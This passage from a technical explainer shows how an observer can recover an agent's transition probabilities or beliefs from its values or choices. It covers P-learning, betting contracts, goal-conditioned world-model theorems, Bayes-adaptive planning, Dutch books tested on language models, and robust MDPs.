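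The number of goals an observer needs depends on how random the transitions are. If every action has one certain outcome, a single goal is usually enough, because the observer can identify the next state as the one whose entry matches the action value. This fails when two states have the same entry, as do squares at the same distance from the exit in a maze with a reward at one exit. Letcher and colleagues prove that adding a small random amount to each reward almost surely removes such ties.

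When transitions are random, the observer generally needs as many goals as there are states to identify the transition probabilities. If each action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 suitable goals are enough when the observer knows which states these are, and 2N − 1 are enough otherwise. The larger number is needed because two rival explanations may use different sets of N successors, so the observer may have to distinguish between probabilities for 2N states. With only one goal, for any number of states from four upwards, some processes have transition probabilities that remain undetermined even when the observer knows the action values of every policy at every discount factor. Observing a single goal over many horizons can therefore reveal a contradiction even when it cannot identify the environment.

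Small errors in the values can also cause large errors in the implied transition probabilities. If two successors are worth 0.50 and 0.51, raising the current value by 0.005 raises the implied probability of the better one by 0.5. The error bound that Letcher and colleagues prove similarly grows when the columns of M are hard to tell apart.

In experiments, they nevertheless recovered accurate models from few goals. In a grid of four rooms, they needed one goal when moves were certain, four when wind disturbed the moves, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. They also trained an agent to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using four goals that depended only on the position of its fingertip. The agent's action values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. This may be because values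 can be too high or too low while the relations between successive values are nearly right. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model also did almost as well as optimal ones on new goals, such as reaching a given joint velocity.

In Reacher, the agent earned a reward only within a fixed distance of its target. For such goals in continuous spaces, their proof that the model is unique requires goals that cover the whole space, so it does not explain why four goals were enough. They do prove that a finite number can suffice if every action has one certain outcome and the reward decreases smoothly with distance from the target. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, they trained one agent on position goals and another on velocity goals. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so they shared most of their errors.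 This suggests that some of the agreement came from the common training and extraction methods rather than from what each agent had learned.

P-learning also requires access to the agent's values, which many agents do not have. However, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a goal-conditioned policy's choices can be enough to recover approximate transition probabilities.

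## Can an agent's beliefs about transitions be read off its choices?

P-learning requires the agent's action values. If an observer can only watch the agent act, one policy for one unknown goal does not determine the transition probabilities that the agent expects. To recover them, the observer must either offer the agent many different rewards or set it many different goals.

### One choice, two explanations

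Suppose a machine has two buttons, each of which delivers either tea or coffee. An agent presses the left button. Each row of the table explains why:

| Utility of tea | Utility of coffee | Chance of tea, left | Chance of tea, right | Expected utility, left | Expected utility, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The agent may press the left button because it likes tea and expects tea, or because it likes coffee and expects coffee. The expected utilities are the same in both cases, so an observer could not tell them apart even by knowing the agent's action values. If the observer knows that the agent prefers tea, the choice shows which button the agent thinks is more likely to deliver it, but not how likely.

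A whole policy for a known goal also reveals little. Suppose the agent maximises a known reward that is not the same in every state, and the observer initially considers all transition probabilities equally likely. Swapping the labels of two actions in one state gives an equally likely environment, and if one of those actions was best there, the other now is. Ties have probability zero, so every policy has the same chance of being the optimal one. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ policies, so learning which is optimal provides 20 × log₂5 ≈ 46 bits of information about an environment with 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 unknown probabilities.

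An older version of the problem concerns bets. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving $10 if it rains and receiving $10 if it doesn't. If money is equally useful either way, they think rain has a probability of ½. But if money is twice as useful when it rains, because they will need a taxi, the same indifference implies a probability of ⅓. In general, choices determine only the product of an event's probability and the utility of the prize in that event. Doubling the utility, halving the probability and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 doesn't change any choice. Savage's theorem derives unique probabilities because it assumes that a prize is worth the same whichever event brings it.

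### An opinion on every contract

Sunehag and Hutter avoid this ambiguity by taking the rewards as given. Write x = (x₁, …, xₘ) for a contract that pays the agent xⱼ if event j happens, and Z for the set of contracts that the agent finds acceptable. Their conditions for a rational agent, described earlier, imply that there are probabilities pⱼ such that the agent accepts every contract with Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ > 0 and rejects every contract with Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ < 0. The proof shows that Z is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane, except that the agent may treat contracts on the plane itself either way:

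- A contract x is acceptable exactly when −x is rejectable, so the rejectable contracts form the set −Z. Since the agent judges every contract, Z and −Z together fill the whole space. Both are convex, because Z contains all sums and positive multiples of its members.
- The interiors of Z and −Z do not overlap. If some x were in both, −x would be too. Adding contracts near x to contracts near −x would then put a small ball around the zero contract into Z, and multiples of that ball would fill the space. Z would contain contracts that always lose, which the conditions forbid.
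- A plane therefore separates the two interiors. It passes through the zero contract, which is both acceptable and rejectable. Because Z and −Z leave no gaps, each fills its own side.

The plane's coefficients cannot be negative, since the agent accepts any contract that cannot lose, such as one that pays 1 in one event and 0 in all others. Dividing the coefficients by their sum gives the agent's probabilities. For example, an observer can find the agent's probability of rain by offering contracts that pay 1 if it rains and cost c if it doesn't. If the agent accepts them when c is below 3 and refuses when c is above 3, its probability of rain is 0.75, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

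This works only if the agent has a view on every contract. Suppose an agent accepts a contract only if the expected payoff is at least zero for every probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.6. It then has no opinion on a contract that pays 1 if it rains and loses 1 otherwise, because the expected payoff could be anything from −0.4 to 0.2. Its choices reveal a range of probabilities, much as an agent with preferential gaps has a set of utility functions. For a single task, an agent may need even less. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, someone choosing between two pizza companies with equally good pizzas at the same price only has to believe that one of them delivers on time more often.

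### From bets to actions

When actions affect what happens, Sunehag and Hutter treat each action as a separate environment. They suppose that both environments run, with event i following action a₁ and event j following action a₂. They then treat a preference for a₁ with contract x over a₂ with contract y as acceptance of a combined contract that pays xᵢ − yⱼ. By the same theorem, there are probabilities P(i|a₁) and P(j|a₂) such that the agent takes a₁ when a₁ has the higher expected payment.

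In the drinks example, the observer could pay the agent 1 if it presses the left button and gets tea, or a fixed amount c if it presses the right button. If the agent switches to the right button when c rises above 0.8, it thinks the left button delivers tea with probability 0.8. The method requires an agent that cares only about the payments. If the agent also likes tea, or enjoys pressing the left button, its choices again depend on both its beliefs and its tastes.

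Sunehag and Hutter handle a sequence of decisions by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision at the start. A contract can then pay a different amount for every history of actions and observations. The agent's preferences imply probabilities for what it will observe, given the history so far and its future actions. These probabilities can depend on the whole history, so they need not be the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process.

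Requiring the agent to judge every contract is demanding, because each contract specifies a payment for every possible history. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories of ten steps.

In one case from Sunehag and Hutter's paper, an agent's choices again fit more than one set of beliefs. Suppose an agent does not know which of two environments it is in, and the best attainable total reward is 9 in the first and 1 in the second. If it considers them equally likely and maximises its expected reward, it makes the same choices as an agent that gives the first environment a probability of 0.9 and maximises the expected *fraction* of the attainable reward. Sunehag and Hutter show that one can always convert between these two descriptions when the attainable rewards have suitable limits, though the two agents start to differ once they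 update their beliefs. To infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, an observer must therefore know which quantity the agent maximises.

Sunehag and Hutter's conditions don't require the probabilities to be accurate. An agent that is sure the left button delivers tea can satisfy all the conditions even if the button always delivers coffee.

### How a switch between two goals reveals a probability

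*General agents contain world models* uses instructions instead of bets. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind study goal-conditioned policies, which take a goal as input and act to achieve it. The observer sets the goal, so does not have to infer it. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities stay fixed, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

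A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then immediately turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to some maximum depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy succeeds half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time.

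To estimate p = P(s'|s,a), the observer tells the agent to take action a in state s n times, returning to s after each attempt. The agent can succeed in either of two ways:

- take action a on the very first step, and then have *at most* k of the n attempts lead to s';
- take some other action b on the very first step, and then have *more than* k of the attempts lead to s'.

The first action shows which alternative the agent is pursuing. Because the agent can always return to s, the number X of attempts that lead to s' has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. In the corridor, a move to the right from the middle square succeeds with probability 0.8. For ten attempts, the chances are:

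| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | More than k |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | At most k |

An optimal agent switches at k = 8, the median of X, which is always within 1 of np. The algorithm subtracts ½ from this k and divides by n, which gives an estimate of 0.75. Raising k, like raising the cost c in the rain contracts, changes the odds until the agent switches.

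An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. It can pursue the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. In the corridor, an agent with δ = 0.2 must still switch at 8, while one with δ = 0.6 may switch at 7, 8 or 9. Whatever the switching point k\*, both P(X ≤ k\*) and P(X ≥ k\*) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number falls far from its mean, then implies that the estimate k\*/n differs from p by at most

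√[ p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ].

A goal with n attempts has depth N = 2n + 1, so the paper writes this bound as √[2p(1 − p)/((N − 1)(1 − δ))]. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

With p = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and 1,000 attempts, the estimate is off by at most 0.014. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate would need 8,000 attempts for the same guarantee. An accurate estimate is therefore possible at any failure rate below 1, provided the agent maintains that rate for sufficiently deep goals. Rare transitions are harder to estimate accurately: if p is 0.001, even a perfect agent's choices over 1,000 attempts leave a possible error of about 0.001, as large as the probability itself.

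### Agents that look only one step ahead

A second theorem in *General agents contain world models* concerns *myopic* agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. A policy that is optimal for all such goals gives no bound on any single transition probability. The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same consequences. Every policy is optimal for immediate goals in these environments, whatever the consequences are, so any myopic policy is compatible with any transition probability between 0 and 1.

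A myopic agent's choices can still reveal which of two actions is more likely to produce a result. If an optimal agent presses the left button to get tea at once, that button is at least as likely to deliver tea as the right one. The theorem rules out inferring bounds on either probability alone. The either-or goals avoid this limit because the agent compares two possible results of the same action. Even with a single attempt, the agent's choice of goal shows whether p is above or below ½.

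### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The agents learned the transition probabilities from these steps and then planned with the learned model. The extraction algorithm had access only to the agents' choices.

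This algorithm uses simpler goals, which offer a choice between n successes in a row and k failures in a row. In the corridor, the probability is 0.107 for ten successes, 0.2 for one failure and 0.04 for two failures. An optimal agent would therefore choose one failure over ten successes, but ten successes over two failures. The algorithm takes the midpoint between one and two and solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^1.5, which gives p ≈ 0.79.

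The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The errors still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as predicted, where N is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. In this environment, being competent on average was enough for the errors to fall this way.

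For a given amount of experience, increasing the goal depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably came from the agents' models, which further questions could not improve. All the agents had an explicit model, so the experiment shows that choices can reveal a model that an agent is known to have. It does not test whether agents trained without a model acquire one, as the theorem implies they must if they become competent enough.

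### Competence instead of rationality

*General agents contain world models* assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, not that its preferences satisfy axioms of rationality. Because of this success, the agent's choices reveal the real transition probabilities. Savage's theorem has a different purpose, and Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks actions at random, which requires no knowledge of the world.

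The method can also recover an agent's beliefs, even if they are false. Suppose that, according to the agent's own model, its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The proof still works, but the algorithm returns the agent's model instead of the true transition probabilities. This version requires less than Savage's theorem, because a policy specifies only the preferred action in each situation, not a ranking of all actions, and the agent may plan imperfectly. However, it assumes that the agent has a model. In both versions, the theorem shows that a model can be recovered from the policy, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

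### Agents that toss coins

The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent never randomises and observes the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its result for agents that randomise requires a failure rate below ½.

An agent with δ = ½ could act without revealing anything about p. Each time, it could toss a coin to decide its first action and then pursue the corresponding alternative as well as possible. Its chance of success would always be ½, because the chances of the two alternatives sum to 1, and ½ is at least half of the best possible chance for every k. With δ = 0.2, the agent must favour the likelier alternative whenever that alternative's chance exceeds 0.625.

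Cifuentes proves that the error for n attempts is then at most

√[2p(1 − p)L/n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n,  where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

With p = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and 1,000 attempts, this is 0.019 instead of 0.014. L grows without limit as δ approaches ½. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, which offer only two sequences of successes and failures, can reveal p with an error of order (log n)/n. The original either-or goal covers every possible sequence, which means 1,024 sequences for ten attempts.

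### Competence in some places only

A more basic objection is that no real agent is equally reliable at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that a suboptimal agent cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed limit as goals get deeper. If it achieves some goal at 90 per cent of the best possible rate, and a longer goal requires achieving that goal 22 times, its success rate on the longer goal falls to about 10 per cent of the best possible (0.9²² ≈ 0.098).

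The proof covers only policies without memory. It also assumes that the agent makes the same mistakes when the short goal is part of a longer one, although a goal-conditioned policy can act differently when its goal changes. The result is still a good reason to doubt that an agent's failure rate would stay the same as the number of attempts grows into the thousands. It does not contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth.

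Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between *exactly* r successes in n attempts and exactly r + 1. The larger number is more likely when p is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so each of the n questions tests whether p is above one of n evenly spaced values. In the corridor, with ten attempts, an optimal agent prefers eight successes to either seven or nine, because 0.8 lies between 8/11 and 9/11. The midpoint gives an estimate of 8.5/11 ≈ 0.77.

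For δ below ½, they prove that the error is at most

1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

For p = 0.8 and 1,000 attempts, the two bounds compare as follows, though each δ refers to a different set of goals:

| Failure rate δ | Bound of Richens and colleagues | Bound of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.054 |

The new bound is much tighter for nearly perfect agents but looser for mediocre ones, because its second term does not shrink as n grows. Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67 per cent at n = 100 for their own experiments, compared with 5.31 per cent from the earlier theorem. But n is the number of attempts in their proof and the depth of the goal in the earlier theorem, so the two figures do not assume the same number of attempts. For 100 attempts, the earlier bound would be about 3.7 per cent.

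Their algorithm certifies a transition only if its true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so the observer must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it. This makes the method suitable for auditing an agent in a simulator, but not for learning unknown facts about the world. In a maze with 625 squares, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions the algorithm had certified, and a pen and paper at transitions it had not. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when its goal was to write on the paper.

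### False beliefs or bad planning?

These results differ in what the observer must know, what the agent must be able to do, and whose probabilities they recover:

| Result | What the observer knows | What the agent must do | What its choices reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunehag and Hutter | The reward for every outcome | Judge every contract consistently | Its own probabilities, true or false |
| *General agents contain world models* | The goal | Succeed at deep goals in the real environment | The true probabilities, approximately |
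| The same theorem for subjective models | The goal | Succeed by the standards of its own model | Its own model, approximately |
| Cifuentes | The goal | Succeed in the real environment, possibly with random choices | The true probabilities, approximately |
| Lu and colleagues | The goal and the true probability | Succeed at goals that test one transition | Whether its implied probability is accurate |

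None of them lets an observer explain poor performance from choices alone. Suppose an agent in the corridor switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 5 instead of 8. At k = 5 it pursues an alternative with a 0.03 chance of success when the other has a 0.97 chance, so it is not competent in the real environment. It may plan perfectly but believe that moves succeed only half the time, or it may know that they succeed 80 per cent of the time but be bad at comparing the two alternatives.

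Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent does badly at every goal in some set, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy does well at all of them. At least one transition probability in that environment must differ from the true one by a minimum amount. An observer who assumes that the agent plans well will conclude that it believes it is in this other environment. As in the tea and coffee example, the choices fit more than one explanation, but here the unknown is the agent's planning skill rather than its preferences.

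## What is a consistent policy for an agent that is still learning the transition probabilities?

An agent that is still learning may act differently on two visits to the same state because of what it has seen in between. To an observer who knows only the state and the time, this can look like the reversals that the earlier tests count as inconsistent. The observer can tell learning from inconsistency only by treating the agent's beliefs as part of its situation.

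### Two tries and an unfamiliar action

Suppose an agent has two tries at a task, and its utility is the number of successes on record at the end. On each try it can take a known action, which succeeds with probability 0.55, or an unknown one. The unknown action's chance of success is the same on both tries, either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent considers the two values equally likely.

With only one try, the known action would be better, because the unknown one succeeds with an average probability of 0.5. With two tries, the unknown action also provides information. If it succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the probability that its chance is 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8, so a second attempt would succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it fails, a second attempt would succeed with probability 0.32, and the agent should switch to the known action. Starting with the unknown action therefore gives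 an expected

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.115

successes, against 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 for starting with the known one.

Suppose that the agent has one success on record and one try left. If the unknown action produced the success, the agent takes it again, because its estimated chance of success is now 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the known action. If the known action produced the success, perhaps because someone else made the first choice, the agent has learned nothing about the unknown action and still estimates its chance at 0.5, so it prefers the known one. An observer who doesn't know which action produced the success sees opposite choices in the same state at the same time. If the agent's estimate for the unknown action were fixed at any value other than 0.55, only indifference between one and two successes would explain both choices.

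The *Bayes-adaptive MDP* removes this conflict by making the agent's belief part of the state. As *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes it, the agent starts with a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes what happens. Write b for the current belief, b' for the updated one, and P(s'|s,b,a) for the chance of s' averaged over the candidates with the weights in b. If only the final state matters, the values satisfy

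V(s,b,t) = maxₐ Σₛ' P(s'|s,b,a) V(s',b',t+1),  with V(s,b,T) = u(s).

This is the zero-reward Bellman equation for a larger process whose states are pairs (s, b). The prior determines all the transition probabilities of the larger process, so an observer who knows the prior can apply the tests for known probabilities. In the example, a record of one success with one try left is worth 1.68 under one belief and 1.55 under the other, so a table with a single entry for that record must be wrong under at least one of them. A policy must also take the belief into account. According to *Knowledge is reward* (2021), the best action depends on the past given only the physical state, but not if the belief is also known.

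The agent still cannot expect to do better than one that knows the transition probabilities. An agent that knew the unknown action's chance of success would expect 1.6 successes if that chance was 0.8 and 1.1 if it was 0.2, which averages 1.35.

Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, develops the idea further using two coins of unknown bias. If the agent initially considers every bias equally likely, then after a coin lands heads h times in n tosses, the agent assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. The agent can treat these probabilities as the known transition probabilities of a process whose state is the whole history. From the agent's perspective, this process is equivalent to tossing coins of unknown bias.

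But if the final utility may also depend on the whole history, every policy is coherent, as in Xu's forest. The equation above avoids this because the belief affects the probabilities but not the final utility. The test can then have surprising results. Suppose an agent with the even prior always takes the known action. This looks steadier than the learner's behaviour, but it does not maximise the number of successes:

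- After a success with the unknown action, the agent turns down a 0.68 chance of a second success for a 0.55 chance, so it cannot value two successes more than one.
- After a success with the known action, it chooses 0.55 over 0.5, so it cannot value two successes less than one.

The policy is optimal for an agent that wants at least one success and doesn't care about a second. An observer who doesn't know the prior could also conclude that the agent counts successes but assigns a probability of at most 7/27 (about 0.26) to the chance being 0.8.

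### Bets before and after an observation

So far the agent has updated its beliefs by *conditioning*, which means its new probability for an event is its old probability for that event given what it has observed. David Lewis and Paul Teller defended this rule with a Dutch book argument in which the bets take place at different times.

Suppose the agent will take the unknown action on both tries and overreacts to success. It expects the second try to succeed with probability 0.5. After a success on the first try it will raise this to 0.8 instead of 0.68, and after a failure it will correctly lower it to 0.32. A bookmaker makes three trades at the agent's own prices:

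- Before the first try, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the second try fails. The agent pays 0.50.
- At the same time, the bookmaker buys a promise from the agent to pay, after the first try, whatever the agent's price for such a ticket then is. That price will be 0.20 or 0.68 with equal probability, so the agent charges 0.44.
- After the first try, the bookmaker buys the ticket back at the agent's new price. The agent receives exactly what it owes on the promise.

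The agent no longer has the ticket and has lost 0.06, whatever happened on either try. It can avoid this loss only if its current price for the ticket equals the average of the prices it expects to have later.

This requirement alone does not force the agent to condition, since probabilities of 0.7 after a success and 0.3 after a failure also average 0.5. But the agent may also price a ticket that pays 1 if both tries succeed. At the start, this ticket is worth 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. It is worth 0.7 after a first success and nothing after a failure, so its average later price is 0.35, and the bookmaker can again exploit the difference. In general, let A be the event that the agent bets on and B what it may observe. A ticket on both is worth P(A and B) now. Later it is worth the agent's new probability of A if B occurs, and 0 otherwise. To avoid a loss, the agent must therefore set its new probability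 to P(A and B)/P(B), which is conditioning.

How much the bookmaker can win depends on how large the bets may be. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, require the agent's wealth always to cover the largest possible payments on the contracts it has sold, without counting the contracts it holds. Let D be the total variation distance between the agent's current prediction and its average prediction after updating, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. The largest sure loss, as a fraction of the agent's initial wealth, is then

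D/(1 + D).

The three trades achieve this. If the stake is α, an agent that starts with wealth 1 has 1 − αD left after the initial trades, which must cover a promise that could cost it up to α. The largest permitted stake is therefore 1/(1 + D), which gives the stated loss. For the overreacting agent, D is 0.06 and the loss is 5.7 per cent.

No other set of trades guarantees a larger loss. Let f be the net payoff of the agent's initial contracts on the predicted event, and let L be the sure loss. The agent considers each trade fair at the time, so its average loss, calculated with its later predictions, is the difference between the expected values of f under the two predictions. This difference is at most D times the range of f, and the wealth rule keeps that range to at most 1 − L. Hence L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D).

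The argument assumes that the agent can put a price on its own future prices. An agent that has no idea how it will update cannot price the promise in the second trade. Even without a bookmaker, poor updating can affect what an agent does. An agent that raised its estimate only from 0.5 to 0.54 after a success would see no benefit in trying the unknown action and would settle for 1.10 expected successes. The overreacting agent wrongly expects 1.175 successes, but it chooses correctly and achieves 1.115 on average.

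Reason and colleagues likewise distinguish incoherence in predictions from incoherence that changes a decision. One experiment used eight approximate models to choose which data to acquire next. Two standard formulas for the expected information always give the same result if a model is coherent, but for these models they led to different choices in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. More incoherent models had more distorted scores. The loss from a disagreement depended on how accurate the model's predictions were, not on the degree of incoherence.

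Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the probabilities that three language models gave for future events. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and probability rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, the figure fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These Dutch books involve only bets made at a single time, so they tested updating separately, by comparing models with an exact Bayesian calculation. Models that answered without reasoning soon departed from the calculation, while newer models that could reason before answering came close to it on problems with a simple exact solution.

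### Policies that no other policy beats in every environment

An agent can also waste opportunities without betting at all. Suppose that it knows its utility function and has a finite list of candidate environments. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in at least one. The two-try example has two candidate environments, and the following policies achieve these expected numbers of successes:

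| Policy | If the unknown chance is 0.2 | If the unknown chance is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the known action | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Try the unknown action and repeat it only if it succeeds | 0.68 | 1.55 |
| Always take the unknown action | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Try the unknown action and repeat it only if it fails | 0.47 | 1.40 |
| Take each action once, whatever happens | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.78 | 1.37 |
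| Follow the first policy with probability ⅓, otherwise the second | 0.82 | 1.40 |

Repeating the unknown action only if it fails is a mistake, because repeating it only if it succeeds is better in both environments. No deterministic policy dominates taking each action once, but the lottery in the last row does. The same lottery dominates *Thompson sampling*, a popular shortcut in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current belief and acts as if it were the true one. Having only two tries puts this method at a disadvantage, because the agent has little time to benefit from what it learns.

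The following theorem is a finite version of the idea behind Wald's complete class theorem. Suppose there are finitely many candidate environments, states and actions, and a fixed last step. Policies may depend on everything the agent has observed, and the agent may randomise. Then **a policy is undominated exactly when it is optimal for some prior that gives every candidate environment a positive probability.**

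One direction has a short proof. If a policy π is optimal for such a prior, no policy dominates it. A dominating policy would do at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one, so its average under the prior would be higher, which contradicts the optimality of π.

For the other direction, suppose that π is undominated, and let W(π) be the list of its expected utilities in the candidate environments. There are finitely many deterministic policies π₁, …, πₘ, and any randomized policy gives the same results as a lottery over them. Let dⱼ = W(πⱼ) − W(π), and let C be the set of all sums Σⱼ λⱼdⱼ with every λⱼ ≥ 0.

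- Apart from 0, every vector in C has a negative entry. Otherwise, dividing the λⱼ by their sum would give a lottery over policies that dominates π. So C does not meet the set Δ of vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1.
- Because finitely many vectors generate C, it contains its own boundary. There is therefore a closest pair of points, c\* in C and p\* in Δ. Let v = p\* − c\*, which is not 0.
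- No point of C lies further in the direction of v than c\*. Since C also contains every positive multiple of its points, this implies that v·c ≤ 0 for every c in C, and that v·c\* = 0.
- No point of Δ lies less far in the direction of v than p\*, so v·p ≥ v·p\* = |v|² for every p in Δ. The vectors with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere belong to Δ, so every entry of v is at least |v|² and therefore positive.

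Dividing v by the sum of its entries gives the prior. Since v·dⱼ ≤ 0 for every j, no deterministic policy has a higher average than π under this prior, so no lottery does either.

In the example, only three of the eight deterministic policies are undominated. Which of them is optimal depends on the prior probability that the unknown action has a 0.8 chance of success. Always taking the known action is optimal if this probability is below 0.483, and always taking the unknown action is optimal if it is above 0.848. In between, the optimal policy is to try the unknown action and repeat it only after a success.

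The weights must be positive because an agent that gives an environment zero weight has no reason to act sensibly in situations that can arise only there. Its policy can then be optimal under its own prior and still be dominated.

The theorem also implies that an agent with an undominated policy acts as if it updated by Bayes' rule, even if it never calculates a probability. If the policy could do better after some history it might encounter, judged by the conditioned prior, changing it there would raise its average at the start. This does not apply to situations that the agent's own policy never brings about. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) similarly distinguishes policies that are optimal from a given start from those that are optimal from every state, and compares the latter to game equilibria that require good play even at positions nobody reaches.

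Of the results about loss without a bookmaker, this one comes closest to Wentworth's claim that an undominated strategy must be coherent. But it assumes the agent has a utility function, so it does not answer Thornley's objection that an agent may not have one. The prior it provides can also be very bad, and the guarantee covers only the environments on the list.

### Planning for the worst case

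Some agents have a set of possible models and no single prior over them. Such an agent commonly chooses the plan whose worst expected utility over the set is highest. With two tries, it always takes the known action, which has an expected utility of 1.10 under every model. Even if someone else chose the unknown action first and it succeeded, the agent would still prefer the known one, because a success is possible under either model. It has no weights on the models to update, so it learns only from observations that rule a model out.

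Worst-case planning can also make an agent abandon its own plan. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) discusses an example from Peter Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. For instance, the tosses might always match or always differ. Before the agent sees the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is ½ in every candidate model. Afterwards, it could be anything from 0 to 1. This loss of precision is called *dilation*.

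Suppose that after the first toss, the agent can take either a sure 0.4 or a ticket that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. The plans have these expected payoffs in the two extreme models:

| Plan | Tosses always match | Tosses always differ |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the ticket | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always take the sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Take the ticket only after heads | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Take the ticket only after tails | 0.2 | 0.7 |

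At the start, the agent plans to take the ticket, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. After seeing the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, the agent takes the 0.4 instead because the ticket might be worth nothing. This policy is dominated, because the original plan earns more in every model. Under any single prior, the chance of heads would have to be at least ½ after one of the two possible results, so no single prior could lead to this policy.

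Grünwald and Halpern explain the change of plan as a switch between two games against a bookie who picks the model least favourable to the agent. In the first game, the bookie picks before the first toss, and the agent should ignore that toss and keep to its plan. In the second, the bookie picks after seeing the toss, and the agent should take the 0.4. The agent contradicts itself because it plans for the first game and then plays the second.

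Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's *rectangularity* condition prevents this. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) explains that a set of models is rectangular if it can be built by freely combining, stage by stage, all the probabilities that its members allow. The coin models fail this condition. One model makes tails certain after heads and another makes tails certain after tails, but no model in the set does both, because the second toss would then not be fair.

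In a Markov decision process, suppose that the set allows any transition probabilities from a set 𝒫(s,a) for each state and action, independently of what happens elsewhere. The guaranteed value then satisfies its own Bellman equation:

V(s,t) = maxₐ min Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s',t+1),

where the minimum is over the probabilities in 𝒫(s,a). The equation holds because the least favourable model after each next state does not restrict the model after any other. The worst case for the whole plan is therefore the weighted average of the separate worst cases. With the coin, each separate worst case for the ticket is 0, but the two cannot occur together, so the worst case for the plan is 0.5.

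Garud Iyengar was among those who developed this approach for Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that such a dynamic programming equation works in general only for rectangular sets. In these sets, transition probabilities can be combined freely across states and actions, or only across states. If the equation works for another set, some rectangular set gives the same results.

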